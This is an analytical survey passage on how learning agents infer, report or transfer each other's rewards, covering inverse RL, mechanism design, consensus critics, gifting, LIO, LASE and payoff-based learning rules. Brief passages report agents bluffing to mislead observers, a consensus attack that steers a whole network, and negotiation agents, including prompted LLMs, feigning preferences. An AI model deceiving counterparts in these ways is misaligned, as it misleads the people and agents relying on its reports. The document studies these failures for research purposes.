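A designer who needs one reward function must choose it by a rule called a normalisation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two such rules that fix the potential, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Econometricians often set the reward of a reference action to zero in every state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* instead uses least squares, which favours rewards close to zero. Either rule is adequate for predicting an agent in the environment where the observer watched it, because all the compatible rewards predict the same behaviour there, but adding the chosen reward to one's own is riskier.

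The table shows the results of applying several normalisations to Game A when player 2 plays Left. In the last two rows, player 1 has already learned player 2's payoffs except for their scale and zero point, perhaps by using the two doors.

| Normalisation | What it presumes about player 2 | Total for Top | Total for Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true payoffs) | – | 15 | 16 |
| Right is worth 0 | Its payoff from Right doesn't depend on player 1's move | 14 | 6 |
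| Least squares, τ = 1 | It does equally well on average whatever player 1 does | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Equal sums of absolute payoffs | Its payoffs are as large as player 1's in total | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Equal lowest and highest payoffs | Its best and worst outcomes matter as much as player 1's | 10.8 | 11.0 |

Only the last normalisation leads player 1 to the right choice. If player 2's true payoffs were a tenth as large, Top would be right, but this normalisation would still lead player 1 to the same choice as before. Normalising by a reference action works particularly poorly for social terms. In Clean Up, it might mean assuming that standing still is worth the same to an agent whether or not the others have cleaned the river.

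Kampik and colleagues instead split each agent's utility function into two parts. The first is specific to the agent and maps the joint action to its consequences for that agent. The second is shared by all agents and assigns a value to each consequence. In their example, two vehicles reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. The slow vehicle needs 20 time units to get through and the fast one needs 10. Going first is worth 1, waiting 10 units is worth 0.9 and waiting 20 is worth 0.8. If the slow vehicle goes first, it gets 1 and the fast one gets 0.8. If the fast vehicle goes first, it gets 1 and the slow one gets 0.9. This assumes that the same delay matters equally to everyone, which may not hold if one of the vehicles is an ambulance.

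In their examples, Kampik and colleagues multiply the utilities instead of adding them, to introduce some fairness. The fast vehicle goes first, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. Multiplying also removes the problem of scale. In Game A with player 2 playing Left, the product is 54 for Top and 55 for Bottom. Dividing player 2's payoffs by ten changes the products to 5.4 and 5.5, so player 1 still plays Bottom. But multiplying makes the choice depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Adding 2 to each of player 2's original payoffs changes the products to 66 and 65, and player 1 switches to Top.

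### When the observer doesn't know how the agent chooses

All of this assumes that player 2 is trying to get more reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a *planner*, and point out that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

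Suppose player 2 always plays Left in Game A. It may be maximising its true payoffs, minimising payoffs of −9, −1, −11 and −10, or playing Left whatever its payoffs are. If player 1 wants to maximise the sum of both players' payoffs, it should play Bottom under the first explanation. It should play Top under the second (−3 against −6), and also under the third if player 2's payoffs are all zero (6 against 5).

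Watching player 2 in other games doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that minimises the negative of a reward acts exactly like one that maximises the reward in every game. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, "always plays Left" is among the simplest explanations, and reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation about as simple as the true one. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions it can't get from behaviour alone.

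Their argument concerns people, whose planning nobody fully understands. An observer who knows that the other agent is a program trained to maximise its reward has good reason to rule out the reversed explanation. But trained programs also make systematic mistakes, and an observer using the exponential formula will take a repeated mistake for a preference.

### Agents that learn, respond and bluff

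An agent that is still learning doesn't yet know which action is best, so its choices may not reflect its rewards. If player 2 plays Left and Right equally often early in training, player 1 will infer from the formula that both actions give player 2 the same payoff. Player 1 could wait until player 2's behaviour settles, but it may not settle while player 1 is also learning.

Player 2's behaviour also depends on what it expects player 1 to do. Suppose player 2 must choose without seeing player 1's move and expects Top with probability p. In Game A, Left is then better for player 2 by 8p + (1 − p) on average. If player 1 knows p and treats it as fixed, it learns only the value of this sum. If player 1's probability of playing Top changes during training and player 2 updates p to match, player 1 can observe the sum at two values of p and work out both the 8 and the 1. Player 1 can therefore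 learn more when player 2's expectations change, but only if it models those expectations.

If player 2 also has a social term, its behaviour reveals its whole objective, not just its reward. Suppose that in Game A it weights player 1's payoff equally with its own. Even if player 1 inferred this objective perfectly, it would find values of 15 at Top/Left and 16 at Bottom/Left. If it then added its own payoffs of 6 and 5, it would count them twice and get 21 for both outcomes. Two agents that infer each other's rewards can distort each other's estimates in this way.

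Player 2 may also act to mislead. In Game A, playing Right three times against Bottom earns player 2 only 3 points less than playing Left, but raises player 1's belief that the game is Game B from 50 to 98 percent. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that this kind of pretence can benefit the player who does it. Bluffing is easier when the observer assumes that behaviour reflects true rewards.

If both agents have finished learning, the observer may see them repeat a single equilibrium, which reveals little about their payoffs. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with a stag hunt, in which each of two players hunts either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare. If both always hunt the stag, the observer learns only that neither player would gain by switching to the hare alone, so the other payoffs could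 be anything. One compatible set of payoffs makes the stag each player's best choice whatever the other does, and another adds equilibria in which one player hunts the stag and the other the hare. In Game A, an observer that sees only Top/Left learns nothing about player 2's payoff at Bottom/Left, which player 1 would need to know to decide whether to switch.

Freihaut and Ramponi assume instead that the players randomise in a way that balances reward against unpredictability, as in the exponential formula. Every action then occurs sometimes, and they state that the equilibrium becomes unique, but in general uniqueness requires enough randomness. For example, if two players each get 1 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, there is more than one equilibrium when τ is below one half. Even when players randomise, their behaviour doesn't reveal a payoff that depends only on the other player's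 move.

They also bound the number of samples an observer needs to recover the compatible rewards when the players use a pure equilibrium. The bound grows with the number of joint actions, so each additional agent with eight actions multiplies it by eight. It assumes the observer can test any joint action in any state, which is possible in a simulator but rarely outside one.

### Experiments with inferred rewards

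*Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (Potapov and Rodionov, 2013) tested whether one agent could help another without receiving the other's rewards or observing its states and actions. Two agents moved through a small environment where both agents' actions affected the next state. The first agent tried to maximise the sum of their rewards. To estimate the second agent's values, it kept repeating one action in a given state and counted how often that state came up again. It then did the same with its other actions and used the relative frequencies as its estimates.

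An agent's influence over which state comes next can reveal how another agent's actions affect its rewards. If what the first agent does in a state gives the second a high reward, the second has reason to return to that state. This inference requires an environment where the second agent can affect which state comes next, so it wouldn't work in a repeated matrix game with only one state.

The second agent earned least when the first was selfish. It earned almost the same whether the first agent received the second's true rewards or reconstructed its values, and the results were similar in deterministic and stochastic environments. Potapov and Rodionov report only typical results in a bar chart, without numerical values or margins of error, so the comparison shows that the idea can work but not how reliably. They also say that the estimates should generally be normalised, though their experiments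 didn't require it. Visit frequencies and rewards have no common unit, so the two scales may simply have happened to fit.

*Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) uses a more standard form of IRL. A neural network learns Q-values that predict the other agent's actions through the exponential formula. A second step calculates the reward for each move as its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best next action. It then fits a weight to each of a few events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door, and the method scales these weights so that their absolute values add up to the same total as those of the learner's own weights.

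The learner then maximises a weighted average of its own reward and the inferred one, giving its own reward more weight when the other agent's expected reward is much higher than its own. In a small Pac-Man game, Pac-Man's weight on its own reward was 0.27 when it harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed it. The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more often.

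The inferred rewards are less convincing. The ghost's script made it chase Pac-Man 80 percent of the time and move at random otherwise. IRL inferred a reward of 28 for killing Pac-Man and −257 for each step. In another game, the other agent collected pellets locked behind a door. IRL inferred a reward of 10.8 for opening the door and only 1.2 for eating a pellet. In a second layout, where only one of the pellets was behind the door, the inferred reward for opening it was −2.3. The agent needed the door only to reach the pellets, so IRL had probably assigned part of the pellets' value to the door. A learner that used these rewards in a new layout might open doors with no pellets behind them.

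*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) attributes the earlier method's poor results partly to its scaling, and uses the learner's own value function to set the scale instead. A network alters the scene the other agent sees until the learner, given the altered scene, would choose the action the other agent took. For example, if the learner collects red pellets and the other agent collects yellow ones, the network might swap the colours. The learner's Q-value for the altered scene then serves as the other agent's Q-value for the original. A penalty on the size of the alterations keeps walls and floors unchanged.

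Bussmann and colleagues' method assumes that the two agents value the same things. EMOTE assumes only that for everything one agent values, the other values something to a similar degree. Senadeera and colleagues say that EMOTE infers a unique reward function, but the function is unique only because of this assumption.

The table gives the fraction of episodes in which each event occurred. In the hand-coded version, the experimenters specified which objects correspond. The margins of error are mostly between 0.05 and 0.15.

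| Event | Selfish | 2022 method | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, by image | Hand-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens door (other agent locked in) | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Opens door (one pellet locked away) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Harms other agent, first game | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Wins, first game | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Harms other agent, second game | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
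| Wins, second game | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

EMOTE did clearly better than the 2022 method in the first harmful game, where it won more and harmed the other agent at most about half as often. Its lead with the locked pellet is harder to interpret, because it opened the door twice as often as the hand-coded version. The learner opened the door by stepping on a button in front of it, and EMOTE sometimes turned this button into one of the learner's own pellets, because the other agent kept moving towards the door. So a wrong inference about what the other agent wanted may have made the learner more helpful.

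In a further game with two other agents, a selfish learner ate 2.38 and 1.66 of their pellets per episode. A learner using the image version of EMOTE ate 1.75 and 1.08, the same as with the hand-coded version. A learner using relative entropy IRL, an older method, ate 1.90 and 1.26, a difference within the margins of error, and won about as often. EMOTE is therefore not clearly better than earlier IRL at reducing harm in that game, although its inferred rewards looked more plausible.

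Senadeera and colleagues note that EMOTE may fail when the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or have no counterpart among them, as when one agent collects objects and the other explores. In both their studies the other agents follow fixed policies, so IRL isn't tested on partners that learn or bluff. The experiments also can't show whether the learner struck the right balance between its own interests and the other agent's. If all of the other agent's rewards had been a tenth as large, its best policy and its behaviour would have been the same, so the learner would have inferred the same rewards and made the same sacrifices for a tenth of the benefit.

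## Asking agents to report or transfer rewards

An agent that can't observe another agent's rewards, or work out their scale from its behaviour, could ask the other agent to report them. But if the answer affects what the first agent does, the second has a reason to give whichever answer benefits it most.

### Why player 2 exaggerates

Suppose that in Game A player 2 plays Left, and player 1 maximises its own payoff plus 0.4 times whatever payoff player 2 reports. If player 2 tells the truth, Top is worth 6 + 0.4 · 9 = 9.6 to player 1 and Bottom is worth 5 + 0.4 · 11 = 9.4. Player 1 plays Top, and player 2 gets 9. If player 2 instead reports x for Bottom/Left, player 1 switches to Bottom when

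5 + 0.4 · x > 9.6, so x > 11.5

With a weight of w, player 1 switches when the reported gap between the two outcomes exceeds 1/w, which is 2.5 here. The true gap is 2, so a truthful report would not make player 1 switch. A report of 12 is enough, and it raises player 2's payoff from 9 to 11. Reporting less than 8.5 for Top/Left would also work.

This lie raises the total from 15 to 16, but player 2 would tell it whenever it preferred Bottom even slightly. If player 2's true payoff at Bottom/Left were 9.1, it would gain 0.1 from the same lie, and player 1 would lose a full point. If player 1 understands this, it can learn from the report which row player 2 prefers, but not by how much. Lowering the weight doesn't help, because player 2 can report a larger number without losing anything. If player 1 accepts only reports within a fixed range, player 2 can report the two ends of the range.

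Player 1 can't detect the lie from player 2's moves either, because Left is still better than Right in both rows of the false table.

If both players give each other's payoffs as much weight as their own, both want the largest total, so player 2 has no reason to lie. Partial concern isn't enough, because if player 2 also gives player 1's payoff a weight of 0.4, it values Top/Left at 11.4 and Bottom/Left at 13, and still gains by exaggerating.

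### Payments that make honesty pay

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested agents do best by telling the truth. The best-known example is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. A mediator asks every agent what each option is worth to it and picks the option with the largest reported total. Each agent then pays for the harm its report does to the others, which is the difference between what they could have had if it had not taken part and what they get from the chosen option.

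Suppose player 2 is committed to Left in Game A, so the mediator chooses only between Top and Bottom. If both players report honestly, the total reward is 15 for Top and 16 for Bottom, so the mediator picks Bottom. Without player 2's report, it would have picked Top, which is worth 1 more to player 1, so player 2 pays 1 and keeps 10. Player 1 pays nothing, because player 2 alone would also have chosen Bottom.

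Player 2's report can change which option the mediator picks, but it can't change the price of Bottom, which is 1 and depends only on player 1's report. If Bottom were worth only 0.5 more to player 2 than Top, player 2 could exaggerate to get Bottom, but it would pay 1 for a gain of 0.5. Player 2 therefore does best by telling the truth, whatever player 1 reports.

However, the payment can't go to player 1, because player 1 could then claim that Bottom would reduce its payoff by 1.9 and collect 1.9 instead of 1. The money has to leave the pair, so player 1 ends with 5 and player 2 with 10. Their total is 15, the same as at Top/Left without a mediator, and player 1 would rather not have taken part.

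VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose two agents each gain 1 from an option that costs a third agent 5. If both claim to gain 10, either claim alone outweighs the third agent's loss, so neither agent pays anything. The mechanism also assumes that agents know their own values and that payments are worth as much to them as rewards. Agents that are still learning may not know an outcome's value, especially in a Markov game, where they would have to report the value of everything that might follow.

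A variant charges agents for the harm they are *expected* to cause, so all the money can stay among the agents. But it requires the agents to share beliefs about which payoffs are likely, and some may still prefer not to take part.

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analyzed bargaining between a seller and a buyer who each know only their own value for an item. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if both sides report whatever serves them best, no rule can ensure at once that trade happens exactly when the buyer values the item more, that both are willing to take part, and that no outsider has to add money.

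If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, making every worthwhile trade would produce an average gain of 1/6. The best rule without a subsidy produces 9/64, about 84 percent of that, because trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25. VCG would achieve every worthwhile trade, but it would need a subsidy. For example, if the buyer's value is 0.8 and the seller's is 0.5, the buyer would pay 0.5 and the seller would receive 0.8, so somebody else would have to provide the other 0.3.

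In Game A, player 1 is in effect selling its choice of Bottom, which costs it 1 and is worth 2 to player 2. When both players can see all payoffs, they can agree on a side payment, such as 1.5. When payoffs are private, a designer can fix a price in advance instead of asking for reports. Both players would accept a price of 1.5 in Game A. A fixed price fails when the seller's cost is above it or the buyer's gain is below it. In the example with values between 0 and 1, a price of 0.5 achieves 75 percent of the possible gain.

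### Averaging critics instead of reporting rewards

Agents that share a goal can combine what they know without sending each other their rewards. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) consider agents that try to maximise the group's average reward. All of them see the state and everyone's actions, but each sees only its own reward. Each agent trains a critic on that reward, sends the critic's parameters to its neighbours in a communication network, and replaces them with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' parameters. It then uses the averaged critic to improve its policy.

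In Game A, the critic could be a single number for each joint action. Suppose both players start with an estimate of 0 for Bottom/Left. Each time they play it, each player moves their estimate a tenth of the way towards their own payoff, and then they average the two estimates. In the first round, player 1 moves to 0.5 and player 2 to 1.1, so both have 0.8 after averaging. After the second round both have 1.52, and the estimate keeps rising towards 8, the average of 5 and 11. The estimate for Top/Left approaches 7.5. Both players therefore learn that Bottom/Left is better for the pair, although neither has reported a payoff.

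This works because averaging the agents' corrections gives the correction that a single learner would make if it received the average reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge when the critics are linear functions of fixed features. In one version, each agent also has to learn a model of the group's average reward, because its own reward can help train the shared critic but doesn't directly show whether an action was good for the group.

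Zhang and colleagues say that the method protects privacy because agents don't transmit their rewards and can't recover another agent's reward function from the shared estimate. This isn't true for two agents. If player 1 knows that the average payoff is 8 and its own is 5, it can work out that player 2's is 11. Messages can reveal rewards in larger groups too. If a neighbour knows that player 2's estimate started at 0 and moved a tenth of the way towards its payoff, a first message of 1.1 reveals that the payoff was 11.

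Agents can also average less completely. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) compares replacing each critic with an average of its neighbours' critics to adding a penalty, with weight ζ, for differences between them. With a simple squared penalty in the one-number example, player 1's estimate settles at

((1 + ζ) · r₁ + ζ · r₂) / (1 + 2ζ)

This is proportional to r₁ + w · r₂, where w = ζ/(1 + ζ). A designer can therefore use the penalty to set how much weight each agent gives the other's reward, up to but not including the weight it gives its own.

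All of these methods rely on the agents to follow the rules. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, prove that one agent can make the whole network maximise that agent's own objective if it keeps sending out its parameters but never averages in anyone else's. If player 1 does this in Game A, its estimates stay at 6 for Top/Left and 5 for Bottom/Left. Player 2 keeps averaging its own estimates with these, and with a step size of 0.1 it ends up at about 6.3 and 5.5. As the step size shrinks, its estimates approach 6 and 5. Player 2 now prefers Top/Left too, although it would get 2 points more at Bottom/Left. The attacker doesn't have to misstate any rewards to do this, but it could also invent rewards and have the others pursue those.

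A common defence is for each agent to discard the highest and lowest values it receives before averaging. This can also discard values from honest agents with unusual rewards. If four agents have estimates of 5 and one has 11, the true average is 6.2, but removing the highest and lowest values leaves an average of 5. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier defences guarantee only that agents get close to the result they would have reached without an attack. (Byzantine faults can take any form, including deliberate deception.) In their method, agents also pass on their neighbours' messages, so that each agent can compare several copies. They prove that this gives exactly the same result as without an attack if the critics are linear, the network has enough redundant links, and only a limited number of messages are corrupted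 at each step.

However, Lee and Panagou assume that every agent follows the protocol and that attackers can alter messages only in transit. Comparing copies exposes altered messages, but it doesn't catch an agent that sends everyone the same lie about its own critic.

### Giving rewards away

An agent can transfer reward to another agent to change its behavior, instead of asking what that agent wants. The giver then only needs to know whether the change is worth the reward it gives up. In a learning system, the transfer is a number that the recipient's program adds to its own reward, so the recipient's designer has to let other agents affect what the recipient learns.

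In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) gave ten agents in Commons Harvest an extra action that divides a reward of 1 among the agents in front of the giver. They tested three ways to fund gifts. In the first, the giver lost as much reward as it gave. In the second, each agent had a separate gift budget of 40 per episode. In the third, an agent's gift budget grew by 1 for every two apples it collected. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

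Without gifts, the agents became greedy and exhausted the apples between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500. They later recovered by using the beam to limit how many agents ate. Agents with gift budgets went through the same collapse, but agents whose gifts were deducted from their own rewards largely avoided it and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than the others.

But generosity doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Training made agents take random actions, so they sometimes gave away rewards by accident. Lupu and Precup think that agents learned to remove others from in front of them to avoid these losses, and so were already good at using the beam when apples became scarce. They also found signs that gifts encouraged restraint for a while. But in all three versions, agents had almost stopped giving by the end of training, because each did better by accepting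 gifts without returning them.

These agents didn't need to see anyone else's rewards or actions. But they couldn't tell each other apart, so they couldn't stop giving to those that never gave back. Lupu and Precup suggest that lasting exchange would require a way to identify such agents.

### Learning what to pay for

An agent using ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble learning that a gift of reward was worthwhile, because the recipient changes its behaviour only after it has learned from the gift, often several episodes later. Yang and colleagues designed Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) to deal with this delay. A LIO agent has a separate network that takes its own observation and the other agents' actions as input and outputs how much reward to give each agent. The agents play an episode, the recipients update their policies using the gifts, and the agents play again. The giver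 then calculates how a small change in its gifts would have altered the recipients' updates, and through them its own reward in the second episode. It adjusts the network to increase that reward minus a penalty for the amount it gave away.

In the two- and three-agent versions of Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one agent specialised in cleaning, and the other gave it rewards while collecting nearly all the apples. Their combined reward approached that of a central learner trained on both agents' rewards.

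LIO still requires the payer to have a lot of information about the recipients. In its basic form, the payer has access to their policy parameters and learning updates. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from behaviour, but it uses the recipients' observations, actions and individual rewards. The payer may not need those rewards if the recipients use a simple policy gradient. The payment is added to the recipient's own reward, so the effect of a small change in payment on the update doesn't depend on that reward. The payer would still need the recipient's updated policy, which it could estimate by watching the next episode.

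A LIO agent can take advantage of a simpler learner. In the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. When the researchers paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent defected and paid the other to cooperate. A payment of 1.5 would leave each with −1.5, which is better for both than mutual defection. But if the payments stopped and the recipient kept cooperating, it would get −3.

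Chelărescu's (2021) master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of exploitation in a two-agent Escape Room where leaving through the door earned 1.1 instead of 10. One LIO agent kept pulling the lever after the other had stopped rewarding it, and ended up worse off than if it had never moved. Chelărescu then let agents refuse these rewards. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and neither agent opened the door.

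Letting agents refuse payments might work better in an easier test. In this one, the agent that pulls the lever loses 1 and the door is worth 1.1 to the other agent, so only payments between 1 and 1.1 make both better off, compared with 1 to 10 in the original game. The sender also lost as much when a payment was refused as when it was accepted, which probably discouraged offers. Senders can also lose by paying too much. In Clean Up, the agent that ate the apples paid the cleaner so much that it ended with −60, while the cleaner got about 100. Two independent learners earned about 5 each.

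### Paying partners that help

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* presents LASE, whose agents decide how much to give by estimating how much each partner has helped them. With two agents, the share of its reward that agent 1 gives away is

share = (Q₁(what agent 2 did) − average of Q₁ over what agent 2 might have done) / (highest Q₁ − lowest Q₁)

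Here Q₁ is agent 1's own expected return, and the average uses agent 1's prediction of agent 2's behaviour. If the result is negative, agent 1 gives nothing. Agent 1 needs to see agent 2's actions but not agent 2's rewards.

In Game A, this can lead to the largest total payoff. Suppose each player expects the other to pick either action half the time. At Bottom/Left, each gives away half of its payoff, so both end with 8. At Top/Left, player 2 gives nothing because Top leaves it worse off than it expected, while player 1 gives away half of its 6, leaving it with 3. Player 1 therefore learns to play Bottom, even though neither player sees the other's payoffs.

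But the gifts shrink as the players learn to expect each other's help. If each player expects the other's helpful action with probability p, it gives away a share 1 − p of its reward when the other takes that action. With player 2 on Left, player 1 gets 11 − 6p from Bottom and 6p from Top, so it returns to Top once p exceeds about 0.92. Both players do better than their original 6 and 9 only while p is between two thirds and five sixths. The shrinking gifts may help explain why LASE agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ended up cooperating about 93 percent of the time instead of always. They also give a partner a reason to be unreliable, since predictable help earns less.

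In the larger experiments, gifts became smaller than when agents expected every action to be equally likely, but they didn't disappear. In a four-agent Clean Up, agents were still giving away about 35 percent of their rewards late in training. One agent did all the cleaning and received the most gifts. On a scale where 1 means equal returns, the LASE group scored 0.80 after gifts. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward scored 0.50 but earned more overall. When a LASE agent played with scripted partners, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that only looked for apples.

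A LASE agent judges a partner only by how that partner affects it. It may therefore reward a partner that helps it by harming a third agent, and it can't recognise when it could help another agent at little loss to itself. Player 1's gifts can change what player 2 does, but player 1 would give the same gifts in Games A and B, whatever player 2 gains or loses.

### Negotiating in words

Agents that negotiate in language can tell each other their values, but they still have a reason to mislead. In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained neural networks to divide books, hats and balls through written dialogue. Each agent had private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised negotiating to increase their own scores. Some pretended to want an item worth nothing to them so that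 they could later concede it, a tactic the researchers had not programmed.

Later language models can follow a deceptive strategy when asked to. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) that models told to act desperate improved their payoffs by 20 percent against GPT-4. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the figure is weak evidence of how easily current models would be fooled. Because the models were told to act this way, the experiment also doesn't show whether they would misstate their values unprompted.

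The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem also applies to these conversations if both agents pursue only their own payoffs and play an equilibrium, because any procedure that ends in a deal, however long the discussion, counts as a mechanism. Agents that always tell the truth could avoid this limit by revealing their values and splitting the gain. But if only one of them is honest, the other can find out the lowest price the honest agent would accept and offer barely more.

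## Cooperating on one's own rewards alone

An agent that learns only from its own rewards, and perhaps from the actions it sees, can't be misled by false reports or wrong guesses about other agents' rewards. Some learning rules of this kind lead a whole group to its largest total payoff, even though no agent finds out what another earned.

### Searching for an equilibrium by trial and error

In regret testing, each player draws a random mix of actions and plays it for a fixed number of rounds. It then checks whether playing a single action throughout would have earned it noticeably more. If so, it draws a new mix at random, and otherwise it usually keeps the old one. A player that sees only its own payoffs can estimate how much more each action would have earned by trying it a few times at random moments and comparing the results with its average payoff in the other rounds.

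In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) prove that such rules bring play arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player game, even if neither player knows it has an opponent. Germano and Lugosi extended the method to games with more players. But the search is slow. According to Talebi, it takes on the order of (1/ε)^C rounds to come within ε of an equilibrium, where C is proportional to the total number of actions across all players. At ε = 0.1, raising C by 1 makes the search ten times as long.

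Trial-and-error learning, which H. Peyton Young proposed in 2009, is a method for finding equilibria in which no player randomises. Each player stores a benchmark action, the payoff it expects from that action, and a label called a mood. A content player repeats its benchmark action but occasionally tries another, and adopts the new one if it gives a higher payoff. If its payoff falls when it has not changed its action, it becomes watchful. If the next payoff is also lower than expected, it becomes discontent and picks actions at random. The higher its latest payoff, the more likely it is to become content again. A player in the fourth mood, hopeful, waits for a second good payoff before it raises its expectations.

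Suppose both players in Game A are content at Bottom/Left, with payoffs of 5 and 11. Player 1 tries Top, gets 6 and adopts it. Player 2 gets 9 twice in a row and becomes discontent. After some random play, the two are likely to settle at Top/Left. If either player experiments once from there, it earns less and returns to its benchmark before the other becomes discontent. The rule therefore leads the players to the equilibrium and away from the joint action with the larger total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, it leads to mutual defection.

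If a game has several equilibria, the formula for becoming content again affects which one the players reach. Talebi tested three formulas in a game with two equilibria, one that gives each player 2 and another that gives one player 1 and the other 4. Under the three formulas, the players spent about 47, 71 and 12 percent of their time at the first equilibrium. A variant by Pradelski and Young selects the equilibrium with the largest total reward, but in Game A that equilibrium is still Top/Left.

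### A rule that finds the largest total

Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, drop the requirement that the outcome be an equilibrium. Their rule has only two moods, content and discontent. The designer first rescales all payoffs by the same factor so that they lie between 0 and 1, then picks a small number ε and a constant c at least as large as the number of agents. Each round has three steps:

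1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another. A discontent agent picks any action at random.
2. If a content agent repeated its benchmark action and received exactly its benchmark payoff, it changes nothing.
3. Any other agent stores the action it has just played and the payoff u it has just received as its new benchmarks. It becomes content with probability ε^(1 − u), and discontent otherwise.

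With ε = 0.01, an agent becomes content 63 percent of the time after a payoff of 0.9 and 10 percent of the time after a payoff of 0.5.

Two discontent agents settle on a joint action only if both become content there. The probability of this is roughly proportional to

ε^(1 − u₁) · ε^(1 − u₂) = ε^(2 − (u₁ + u₂))

so it depends on the sum of their payoffs. Once both are content, they stay until one of them experiments, which is equally rare at every joint action. An experiment usually changes the other agent's payoff as well, so both become discontent and start searching again. The agents therefore spend most of their time where the total is largest, provided that ε is small enough. Marden and colleagues prove this for any number of agents, if all of them follow the rule and the payoffs have no special ties.

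Player 2's payoffs affect player 1 only through player 2's actions. A discontent player 2 keeps changing its action, which changes player 1's payoff and makes player 1 discontent too. In Game A they settle most easily at Bottom/Left, where their total payoff is 16, and in Game B at Bottom/Right, where it is 501.

### What the rule requires

The rule can be extremely slow when two totals are close. Dividing the payoffs in Game A by 12 gives scaled totals of 16/12 at Bottom/Left and 15/12 at Top/Left. For small ε, the agents spend about (1/ε)^(1/12) times as long at Bottom/Left as at Top/Left. With ε = 0.01, this ratio is less than 1.5. A ratio of 9 requires an ε of about 3.5 trillionths, and two discontent agents would then need more than 50 million rounds to settle for the first time. They would hardly ever experiment after that, so if they settled at the wrong joint action, they would stay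 there for longer than any real system runs.

Rescaling also raises the problem of comparing rewards between agents again. The designer has to divide everyone's payoffs by the same number, and so must know the range of all of them. If each player divided by its own largest payoff instead, the rescaled payoffs would be the same in Game A and in the version where player 2's payoffs are a tenth as large. The rule would then favour Bottom/Left in both, although Top/Left has the larger total in the second.

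The game must also be *interdependent*, meaning that every group of players can affect the payoff of at least one player outside it. Suppose a factory earns 6 if it pollutes a river and 5 if it doesn't, while a fish farm downstream earns 9 if the factory pollutes and 11 if it doesn't. If nothing the fish farm does affects the factory, the fish farm's discontent doesn't either, so the factory spends most of its time polluting, although the total payoff is higher when it doesn't.

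Random payoffs are a problem for this method because a content agent reacts to any departure from its benchmark payoff. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) adapts the method to random disturbances that are independent from round to round and take finitely many values. In an interdependent game, the states that agents visit most as experiments become rare are still those in which every agent is content and the group's welfare is maximised.

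Later methods let agents tell each other their moods. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) describes one by Menon and Baras in which each agent sends one bit, content or discontent. The game then no longer has to be interdependent, as long as the agents' effects on one another and their communication links together connect the group. Some newer methods also have explicit guarantees for a finite number of rounds. A wind farm is a natural application, because one turbine's wake reduces the output of others and the owner wants the largest total output. If the turbines have separate owners, however, an agent might falsify its one-bit message, as it might any other report.

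### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule always converges to a Nash equilibrium. Their theorem doesn't cover the rule of Marden and colleagues, which is randomized, keeps a memory and is not designed to reach an equilibrium.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's theorem concerns selfish players who might abandon their learning rule, and such players have good reason to abandon this one. In Game A, if player 1 plays Top in every round while player 2 follows the rule, player 2 plays Left most of the time and player 1 gets 6 instead of 5.

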